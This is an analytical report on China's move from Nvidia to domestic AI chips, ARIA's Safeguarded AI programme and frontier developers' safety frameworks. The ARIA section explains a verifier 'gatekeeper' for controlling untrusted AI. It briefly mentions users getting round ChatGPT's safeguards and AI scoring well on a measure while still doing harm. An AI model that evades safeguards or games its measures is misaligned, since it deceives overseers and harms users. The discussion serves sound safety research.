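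Outside experts found the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG little more than a year after publication, much faster than they found the one with SIKE, but NIST took almost seven more years to withdraw the method. Public scrutiny therefore wasn't enough while NIST could ignore the results. In the post-quantum competition, NIST asked for attacks before committing to a method. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* also lists public status reports on the rounds, which make it harder to ignore a serious objection. These safeguards still matter because the 2026 executive order tells NIST to consult the NSA on its technical guidance to agencies.

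## China's move from Nvidia to domestic AI chips

Since 2025 the Chinese government has pressed AI developers to switch from Nvidia's chips to domestic ones, so that the United States can't hold back China's AI industry by withholding chips. A developer that switches must rewrite a lot of its own software and usually gets slower chips in return. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told AP that his company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before American export controls shut it out.

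Chinese companies now buy far more domestic chips and run many of their models on them. American export controls explain a large part of this change. But the companies still train most of their best models on Nvidia chips, often in other countries.

### Why CUDA binds developers more tightly than the chip

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that calculate in parallel and constantly exchange results. Developers usually describe the model in a framework such as PyTorch, which can in principle work with many kinds of chip. The framework calls libraries of fast routines. For Nvidia's chips, programmers write these routines in CUDA, the company's own programming platform. McMahon points out in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* that CUDA works only with Nvidia chips.

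When Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, programmers needed chips to test their software on, and customers would not buy the chips without software. Nvidia solved this by giving CUDA away and making it run on gaming cards that many people already owned. The video-game market thus supplied CUDA's first programmers as well as the hardware for neural networks.

Buyers can make up for slower domestic chips by using more of them. Two chips that each work half as fast as an Nvidia chip can roughly replace it, although they use more electricity. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, Huawei's large systems can outperform one of Nvidia's by using more chips. But adding chips doesn't help with programs written in CUDA, which Huawei chips can't run.

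In August 2026 the South China Morning Post's *China's top AI is still trained on Nvidia chips* reported how much time and money developers thought a switch to domestic chips would take. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary, *Nvidia chips*, the article's main conclusion was that these demands are badly slowing Beijing's push for self-sufficiency. James Wang, who develops models at a research institute in Shanghai, expected a move to Huawei's Ascend chips to add at least 50 per cent to his team's time and costs, according to VTC News' Vietnamese account of the article, *Chip nội địa phát triển, ngành AI Trung Quốc vẫn khó rời*.

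An engineer in Beijing who does this work said the effort depends on the model. Training an open-source model such as DeepSeek's on Ascend would take two or three engineers about an extra month, because they could use existing tools. A new model such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 might take ten engineers more than six months, which is over 60 engineer-months instead of two or three. Once somebody has moved one model, moving similar ones takes less work, which is an increasing return to adoption.

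These are rough estimates from two people. If they are about right, the delay matters more than the wages, because ten engineers cost very little compared with training a frontier model. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months, so moving to Ascend could put it a whole model generation behind competitors that didn't switch.

Huawei has tried to make switching easier. It published the source code of CANN, its alternative to CUDA, in August 2025, and has worked to make PyTorch run well on its Ascend chips. Chinese chip makers, whose chips are incompatible with each other as well as with Nvidia's, also formed an alliance to let developers write code once and run it on any member's chips. Even the state-run Global Times cites a government research institute's warning that moving models between platforms is expensive for companies. Beijing is moving developers from one shared platform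 to several, so each new platform has fewer users to improve it.

### Halts, bans and import approvals

The US government began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. Nvidia later sold China weaker chips that complied with the rules, including the H20. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 too. It later agreed to allow sales again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

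In August 2025 Beijing told leading cloud companies to stop buying the H20 while it examined alleged security risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*. In September China's internet regulator told companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, as Ngày Nay's *Đằng sau lệnh cấm chip Nvidia của Trung Quốc* reports.

By November 2025, Chinese government guidance also required any new data centre with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. Regulators barred ByteDance, TikTok's owner, from using Nvidia chips in its new data centres, two employees told The Information. ByteDance had bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company.

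A milder rule required public data centres to use domestic products for at least half of their chips. Operators then struggled to run models that developers had built on Nvidia hardware, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s GPU Software Makes Chinese Efforts To Switch To Domestic AI Chip*. Like the US government's OSI mandate, the rule governed purchases without guaranteeing that they would be useful.

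Beijing then began to control imports. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Chinese companies to buy the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Within weeks Beijing asked some companies to halt their orders, according to Reuters' *China Asks Tech Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia H200 AI Chips* (2026). In July 2026 it partly relented and let companies apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) put the possible total below 200,000. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company had to keep most of the H200s the United States allowed it to buy outside mainland China.

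All of these measures dealt with buying or installing chips. On 22 May 2026 China's planning commission also addressed software. Its spokesperson, Li Chao, said it was guiding developers of domestic large models to do more to adapt them to domestic chips, according to an industry bulletin, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026). The bulletin mentions no deadline or penalty, which makes this the weakest of the measures, but it comes closest to addressing the actual obstacle, which is adapting the software.

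### Why estimates of Nvidia's share range from zero to a third

The market research company IDC counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000 (figures reported by The Standard). IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia's share had been about 64 per cent a year earlier, though other estimates are much lower.

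| Source | Period | What it describes | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | First half of 2026 | AI chips shipped | 34% |
| Bernstein | 2026, forecast | AI chips | About 8% |
| TrendForce | 2026, forecast | High-end AI chips | About 10% for all foreign makers |
| Jensen Huang | May 2026 | Nvidia's own sales | Zero |

Bernstein, an investment research firm, and TrendForce, a market research firm, made forecasts for a full year. If China buys 4 million AI chips in 2026, as it did in 2025, Bernstein's forecast of an 8 per cent share for Nvidia would mean 320,000 chips. IDC counted more than twice as many Nvidia chips in six months. Either Bernstein's forecast was badly wrong or Bernstein and IDC are counting different chips.

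Huang's figure of zero probably covers only official sales. Tom's Hardware says that Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026. In that case, his figure and IDC's 34 per cent can both be right only if IDC included chips that reached China in other ways, such as smuggling or resale. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it had counted. Huang also has a reason to prefer the lowest number, because he is campaigning against export controls that he says handed the market to Huawei.

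TrendForce's forecast implies that domestic makers will double their share of the high-end market while Chinese developers get about 9 per cent fewer chips, so the share can mislead even if it is correct. TrendForce expects the domestic share to rise from 45 to nearly 90 per cent and domestic shipments to grow by 83 per cent. For every 100 chips sold in 2025, 45 were domestic. Growth of 83 per cent would raise that to 82, and if those 82 chips were 90 per cent of the market, the total would be about 91.

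IDC's figure is the most useful of the four because it counts shipments rather than forecasting them. But it counts weak and strong chips equally, and it covers only chips in China, so it misses the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It shows that domestic suppliers have gained a lot of market share, but it doesn't show that they provide most of the computing power.

### Running models and training them

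A company can run a finished model (inference) on a fairly small group of chips. Training is harder to move to domestic chips because thousands of them must work together for weeks, and slow connections or unstable software can ruin the whole run. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that developers trained over 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware.

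DeepSeek is the best-known case of a developer that tried to switch. It had trained its R1 model on about 50,000 Nvidia chips, and the authorities reportedly persuaded it to train the successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware, the chips were unstable, the connections between them were slow and Huawei's CANN software was inadequate. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model* relays a similar account from the Wall Street Journal, which adds that some of the Nvidia chips were allegedly smuggled. DeepSeek did not confirm any of this. It may also have had only a few months to learn CANN, in which case the failure is better evidence of how long it takes to change software than of the chips' quality.

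In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, its first model optimised to run on Huawei chips. Two people in the chip industry told the New York Times that DeepSeek had still trained V4 on Nvidia chips (*Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*, in The Business Times). The release nevertheless prompted ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba to approach Huawei within a week about orders for its new Ascend 950, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026). Like an early mover in the ten-developer example, DeepSeek made the new platform more attractive to the others.

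The strongest claim about training on domestic chips comes from the food-delivery company Meituan. In June 2026 it released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and said it had trained and run the model entirely on 50,000 domestic chips. It did not name the supplier, which makes the claim hard to check. If it is true, Chinese chips can already train a very large model, but we can't tell from this how much longer training took or how much more it cost than with Nvidia chips.

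The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that Alibaba's chief executive has since said the company is training its next generation of Qwen models on its own chips, and that DeepSeek is reportedly training its next models on Huawei's. Global Times gives the developer Zhipu as an example of domestic training, but it reports only that a Zhipu model ran on 100,000 domestic chips during a trial, which sounds like inference. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reports that as late as November 2026, an analyst at the research firm Omdia said Chinese companies were using Nvidia's most advanced chips for training.

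### Too few chips to switch to

Beijing can tell companies not to buy Nvidia chips, but it can't quickly provide enough replacements. To supply 90 per cent of a 4-million-chip market, Chinese makers would have to produce 2.2 times as many chips as in 2025. American export controls also keep them from buying the best chipmaking equipment.

High-bandwidth memory, which feeds AI chips data quickly enough to keep them busy, is another bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then, Nvidia's chips will also do about nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. If these estimates are right, Chinese developers using domestic chips could not match American developers through better software alone.

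### Beijing's effect and Washington's

For most of this period both governments were reducing the supply of Nvidia chips in China, so the fall in shipments can't show which government caused it. The most informative episodes are those in which one government allowed something the other did not.

Nvidia's H200 chip is the best test of Beijing's influence. By May 2026 the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each. Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), and a person familiar with the matter said that buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In July a US official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The companies had wanted the chips. Some had placed orders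 and Tencent had signalled that it would buy, according to Trivium China (2026), an analysis firm.

This test isn't perfect, because the terms of sale may also have deterred buyers. The US government wanted a quarter of the revenue, and Nvidia asked for non-refundable payment in advance, which is risky when Washington keeps changing its rules. The same person told Reuters that changes on the American side had partly caused Beijing's shift. But companies had ordered despite these terms, so Beijing's guidance was probably the main reason they did not buy.

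US rules limited where Nvidia could ship its chips but not who could use them over the internet, and Beijing let Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad. Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that the two companies moved training to Nvidia chips in Singapore and Malaysia. Beijing had therefore changed which chips developers installed at home, but they still preferred Nvidia's.

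In November 2026 the US government tightened its rules on this kind of remote access, and the companies responded quickly. Tencent, which had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, is considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. For more than a year before the US change, Beijing's own measures had left the overseas spending in place.

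Rui Ma, a China technology analyst quoted in the Taipei Times (2025), thinks that sanctions and policy help the move to domestic chips but that "market realities do the most". This is partly true of inference. Large companies such as Alibaba can make their own chips more cheaply than they can buy them, and can design them for their own models, so they would have some reason to continue even if Washington and Beijing both withdrew their pressure. It is much less convincing for training, where companies went abroad to keep using Nvidia. The most likely explanation is that Beijing sped up the purchase of domestic chips for use in China, while Washington is doing more than Beijing to move training to Chinese chips.

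Much of the burden of this move falls on AI developers. Trivium China called the refusal of H200s "a huge mistake" that protected chip makers at the expense of AI companies. After the November rule, Z.ai fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". For training, an individual developer would still gain by returning to Nvidia, so this is not yet a coordination problem that a temporary push can solve. It could become one if enough developers build good tools for domestic chips.

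### Did the model architecture change too?

Changing chips did not require a different kind of AI. V4, Kimi K3 and LongCat-2.0 are all large language models that their developers have adapted to Chinese hardware.

The Chinese state funds alternatives to large language models. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes prominent Chinese scientists who doubt that language models alone will lead to general intelligence. It also describes state-backed research on other routes, including brain-inspired AI. CSET warns that if language models fall short, Western companies that have bet on them may have to catch up with China. Another CSET report, *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), describes a local programme for embodied AI, which learns from data about the physical world.

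The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is one of the best-known centres for such work. It is state-backed and led by Zhu Song-Chun, who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles in 2020. Zhu wants systems that learn many tasks from little data and have values of their own, rather than systems trained on as much text as possible. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a simulated child that sets itself tasks in a virtual home. Tong Tong is an alternative to a language model, but it is a research demonstration and does not compete with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's products.

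SpikingBrain came closer to changing both the chip and the architecture. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained it on chips from the Chinese company MetaX and released it in September 2025. It uses the energy-saving spiking neurons described earlier. But the team built the smaller of its two models by converting one of Alibaba's Qwen models, a Transformer, and training it further, so SpikingBrain still depends on the architecture it is supposed to replace.

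Leading Chinese developers seem to have adopted little of this work in their main models. The closest overlap is linear attention, which SpikingBrain shares with some of the hybrid models that companies adopted without a coordinator.

China's chip policy may even make the alternatives harder to adopt because of the hardware lottery. Developers and chip makers are now adapting popular language models and domestic chips to each other, sometimes before a model is released.

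## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: a funder backs a different approach to AI safety

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, set out to change how developers make AI safe. It is a much smaller coordinator than Beijing, which has tried to change which chips they use. ARIA put £59 million behind a programme called Safeguarded AI. Developers usually train a model on people's feedback and then test it, but ARIA wanted mathematical proof that an AI system would stay within agreed limits.

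The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, hoped for worldwide agreement to use powerful AI only with such proofs in place. ARIA has since stopped counting on that agreement and now mainly funds tools for proving that software is correct and secure.

### How a proof could keep an AI system safe

Testing can find faults but can't show there are none. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding plan, points out that testers try a limited set of questions, while users will ask others. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

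That example comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes an alternative with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions could affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right.

One use Dalrymple suggested was balancing an electricity grid. Suppose that, in the world model, demand can rise by at most 4 megawatts (MW) in a minute, and a wind farm supplying 20 MW may stop at any time. The specification requires that supply never fall short of demand. In the worst minute, the grid loses 20 MW and needs another 4 MW, so the AI controller must keep at least 24 MW of other generation in reserve.

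The controller has 35 MW in reserve and plans to sell some of it to a neighbouring grid. If it sells 10 MW, 25 MW remain, and it can prove in one line that this is enough. If it sells 15 MW, only 20 MW remain, and the grid could fall 4 MW short. No valid proof exists for that sale, so the verifier rejects it and a simple backup controller, which already has its own proof, takes over. For a real grid, the proof would also have to show that the controller can rebuild its reserve after using it and won't overload the power lines.

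Finding such a proof could be very hard, but checking one is much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues think a few hundred lines of code are enough to check one. Engineers could therefore let a powerful, untrusted AI search for the proof, because a false one would fail the check. People would still have to review the world model and the specification. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

The proof is only as good as the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the system stays safe with a probability of at least

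(1 − ε)^n.

A year has 525,600 minutes, so if ε is one in 10 million per minute, the chance of a shortage during the year could be as high as 5 per cent. Guaranteeing a chance below one in 10,000, a limit Dalrymple uses in one of his examples, would require an ε of about one in 5 billion per minute.

### From a proof to an international agreement

A gatekeeper restricts what a developer can do with its model, so a company that used one when its competitors didn't could lose business to them. This is a cooperation problem, and Dalrymple hoped to solve it by changing what the parties stood to gain.

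He argued that countries and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only with quantitative guarantees if researchers could show both that this would make it safe to release unrestricted AI within 15 years and that the restricted systems would meanwhile provide more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted ones. In his simplified model, keeping the agreement could then be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party would gain by being the only one to leave.

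ARIA therefore had to pay for a convincing demonstration, but not for worldwide adoption. It planned to fund mathematical tools, AI models that could use them, and a trial in at least one industry where full use would be worth billions of pounds. This was a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it relied heavily on the trial leading to adoption. Even after a successful trial on an electricity grid, governments would not know whether their rivals would accept 15 years of restraint.

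### Can anyone model the world or define harm?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Formal verification means proving that a system meets a specification. Engineers used it on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 to show that bugs would not make the software fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk to software.

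Other dangers are much harder to model. Dickson argues that to predict precisely what a new virus would do, scientists would have to simulate it in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Scientists would also need detailed measurements of the body to start from. And someone who bought a DNA-making machine with a proof of safety would still have to check that it matched the machine in the proof.

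Dalrymple and colleagues propose narrower proofs for cases like this. Proving that a machine can't make the pathogens on a list doesn't require simulating a human body. But such a proof offers no protection against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

They also reply, more generally, that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model makes those assumptions explicit. Both points are fair, but a weaker guarantee may not be worth much. In the grid example, a tiny chance of error each minute allowed a 5 per cent risk over a year.

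Their boldest reply is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because an AI that wants to cause harm only needs to predict how one plan will turn out, while a proof of safety has to cover everything the AI might do.

Defining harm is a separate problem, because whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could choose something easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI may then score well on the measure and still do harm. They suggest cautious rules that forbid more than necessary, and expect AI to help people write and criticise specifications. They also note that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for. However, people can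 judge a model's answers without defining harm, whereas a proof needs a definition or a learned substitute for one.

These objections are strongest for chatbots and other systems with open-ended tasks, and much weaker for software with a narrow job, where Dickson also expects formal verification to remain useful. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes the method too, but thinks many papers overstate what it can do.

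### ARIA changes course

ARIA had planned to give one non-profit £18 million to develop the AI models for the gatekeeper. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the competition before choosing a winner.

In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview from that month, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants. When a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", he quickly agreed.

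ARIA moved the £18 million to mathematical tools and dropped a planned second round of industrial trials, which were meant to show a safer way to give people access to powerful AI. In an update on its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA said the trials were based on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had proved this wrong.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director in 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, her revised plan of May 2026, she wrote that timely international consensus on the gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme would therefore focus on making society more resilient.

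Dalrymple was blunter in *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said he had assumed in all his work from 2022 to 2025 that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would eventually coordinate, and that he no longer thought this feasible. One reason was a report that China was trying to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines. If China's leaders expect to succeed, they have less reason to accept a slowdown.

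He still thinks the gatekeeper is technically possible. He believes countries would cooperate easily if they all put the chance of a catastrophe at 50 per cent or more, but they don't. He also estimated that only 5 to 12 per cent of economic output comes from tasks that suit the strictest version of the idea, in which people accept an answer only with proof that it is the single best one. An agreement to use the most powerful AI only in this way would have required companies to give up most of their potential market.

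### What the programme funds now

By May 2026 ARIA had committed all its money for tools, according to Ammann. Researchers are developing free software that will let large numbers of AI agents write, store and check proofs together. They have started work on Kolm, a database for proofs. Dalrymple expects useful tools by the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish.

The rest of the money is mainly for cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from ARIA, offered £20 million. ARIA wants to pay three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build software with proofs of its main security properties. Another team will try to break the software. In each eight-week cycle, the builders will work for six weeks and the attackers will have one week. The builders will spend the last week studying the attackers' report and agreeing on their next target with ARIA.

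ARIA has good reasons to start with software. Software's behaviour is much easier to model than a virus's, and in an earlier DARPA programme, verified software withstood expert attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. The main obstacle has been the amount of labour verification takes. Researchers spent about 27 person-years verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, which is about 340 lines per person per year. AI should reduce this labour. In a recent test, language models wrote verified programs from specifications alone in 27 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the programming language.

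ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that the builders may overlook real methods of attack, so it is hiring attackers to look for what the proofs might miss. This kind of testing was criticised in the original plan for giving little assurance on its own, but here it complements the proofs.

In early December 2026, ARIA was still accepting proposals and had not announced which teams it had chosen. Its earlier industrial projects were due to run to their planned end. In one of them, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

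### Failure, adaptation or a smaller success?

ARIA has not achieved its original aim and no longer builds the programme around it. The idea gained some recognition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research topics and cites Dalrymple and colleagues, but it doesn't commit any developer to using a gatekeeper.

Cancelling the £18 million award looks like good management. ARIA changed its plans about a year and a half after the programme began, before it had spent the money, whereas Japan's MITI stayed with logic programming and special hardware for more than ten years. ARIA could drop one part of the programme without starting again because its tools would work with any sufficiently capable AI.

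The change also made the programme much less of a challenge to the way developers work. ARIA now relies on frontier models that companies built by their usual methods, and adds proof tools to them. This makes adoption easier, because a power company benefits from a secure firewall even if nobody else installs one. But proving that a firewall is secure doesn't show that the model that wrote it is safe for other uses.

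ARIA therefore adapted reasonably after a failure, but it's too early to call the result a smaller success. Most of the tools and verified software don't exist yet, and ARIA describes adoption by organisations such as infrastructure operators as the ultimate test.

### What research money can redirect

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much extra money would persuade American medical researchers to move a given distance from their earlier work. The National Institutes of Health funds scientists' own ideas but also invites proposals on topics it chooses, and scientists may have to change direction to apply for these targeted grants. Myers based the estimate on which scientists responded to which invitations, using a model that allowed for competition between applicants.

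He also needed to know whether the grants changed what scientists did or went to people who would have done the same work anyway. So he compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. According to LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the winners published more, and their publications were closer to the funder's chosen topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

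In a 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that it took four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year, to change a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which he called a qualitatively small change. The published abstract gives no figure but still describes the switching costs as large. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, summarises the finding as a premium of only about 65 per cent, so the exact cost is uncertain. Myers also found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than offset the extra cost.

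The draft estimate implies that a scientist with about $330,000 a year would need about $1.33 million a year to move. ARIA's £59 million is roughly $80 million, or $23 million a year for three and a half years. At that price, ARIA could redirect only about 17 scientists. If scientists needed a premium of 65 per cent instead, it could redirect about 40.

ARIA can probably do better than this, since mathematicians don't need medical laboratories and ARIA can choose people who are already close to the subject. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on specification languages and on the analysis of probabilistic programs. The leaders of these projects probably had to change direction less than an AI developer would. But if the effect fades as it did in medicine, the tools will have to be good enough by the end of 2027 for people to keep using them without ARIA's money.

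None of this gives ARIA much influence over companies' budgets. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of Safeguarded AI's £59 million in about an hour. The comparison overstates the gap in research spending, because the $725 billion is capital spending, largely on data centres and equipment. Still, ARIA could not pay companies of this size to give up a profitable product. It has a better chance of influencing them with free tools that they would want anyway.

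Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025. Its own researchers are developing Scientist AI, the system without goals described earlier. As a non-profit, LawZero can keep working on Scientist AI without customers, but, as with ARIA's gatekeeper, that doesn't give companies a reason to use it.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project gives grants to outside researchers working on a range of methods. It doesn't depend on one approach succeeding, and a developer could adopt a useful result without replacing its models. But a grant for a small project is unlikely to be enough to make a very different kind of AI competitive.

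## Common safety practice among frontier AI developers: joint commitments and law

ARIA had too little money to change how the largest AI developers work. Since 2023, however, many of those developers have adopted a common safety practice without being paid to. Each publishes a safety framework, a document that describes the dangers the developer tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. A few companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. Governments then persuaded more companies to promise one, and the European Union and California later wrote frameworks into law.

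Publishing a framework is cheap, but following it can delay a product while competitors release theirs, so developers face a cooperation problem.

### How a framework works

A framework combines a capability threshold, a test and a required safeguard. Suppose a developer decides that a model could do serious damage if it could carry out 30 of 50 practice cyberattacks without help. The developer tests the model on all 50 before release. If the model completes 30 or more, the developer needs a safeguard, such as a filter that stops at least 99 per cent of test requests for help with an attack. If the developer can't build one, it should hold the model back, and for the worst dangers it should stop training.

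In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recommend a margin of safety, because people may get more out of a model after release than the developer did in testing. If better tools could help the model with five more tasks, the developer in the example should act at 25 instead of 30. A developer should also state how much risk it accepts, such as a one in 10,000 chance per year of a particular disaster. Without such a figure, outsiders can't judge whether 30 was a sensible threshold or notice when the developer relaxes its standards.

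The main safeguards either limit what users can do with a model or stop people from stealing it. A developer may need safeguards against theft even for a model it never releases.

### From company policies to an international pledge

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, a few days before the UK and South Korea hosted an online summit on AI safety. At the summit, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed a set of promises known as the Seoul commitments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies joined later. By 2025, 20 had signed.

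*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main promises. Each company would publish a framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. If it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the commitments set no penalty for a company that broke its promises.

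By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. All three Chinese signatories were among the eight that had not. Three companies had frameworks before the summit, so the pledge can account for at most nine. That is a respectable result for a pledge without penalties, but publishing a document was the easiest part to fulfill.

### The EU Code and the state laws

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by 13 independent experts, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models and requires their developers to give the Commission's AI Office a framework.

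Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary, but Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. No major Chinese developer is on the list. Outlook Business (2025) reported that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter because it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in a statement to Euronews (2025) and other media that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond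 the scope of the AI Act".

Meta still has to obey the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and must not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January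 2027.

The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is small for these companies. A developer that expects a new model to earn $10 million a day would lose ten times that amount by delaying the release by a day. SB 53 also holds developers to whatever they chose to write in their own frameworks. This gives them a reason to be vague, because a court would find it harder to tell whether a developer broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures than a promise to block 99 per cent of test requests. Developers may also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (Mondaq).

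### What companies write and what they do

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for the Canadian company Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Low scores are not surprising, because these industries have had decades to develop their standards. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, which means much of the shortfall isn't due to missing knowledge.

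The frameworks were often vaguest on the most important points. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for measures as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits. Stelling and colleagues note that a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

Seven outside experts graded developers' conduct as well as their documents for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They used evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, outside reviews and incident handling.

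| Developer | EU Code | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed by Google | C | C |
| Meta | Refused | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not listed | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not listed | D− | D− |
| xAI | One chapter | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | D | F |
| Mistral | Signed | Not graded | F |

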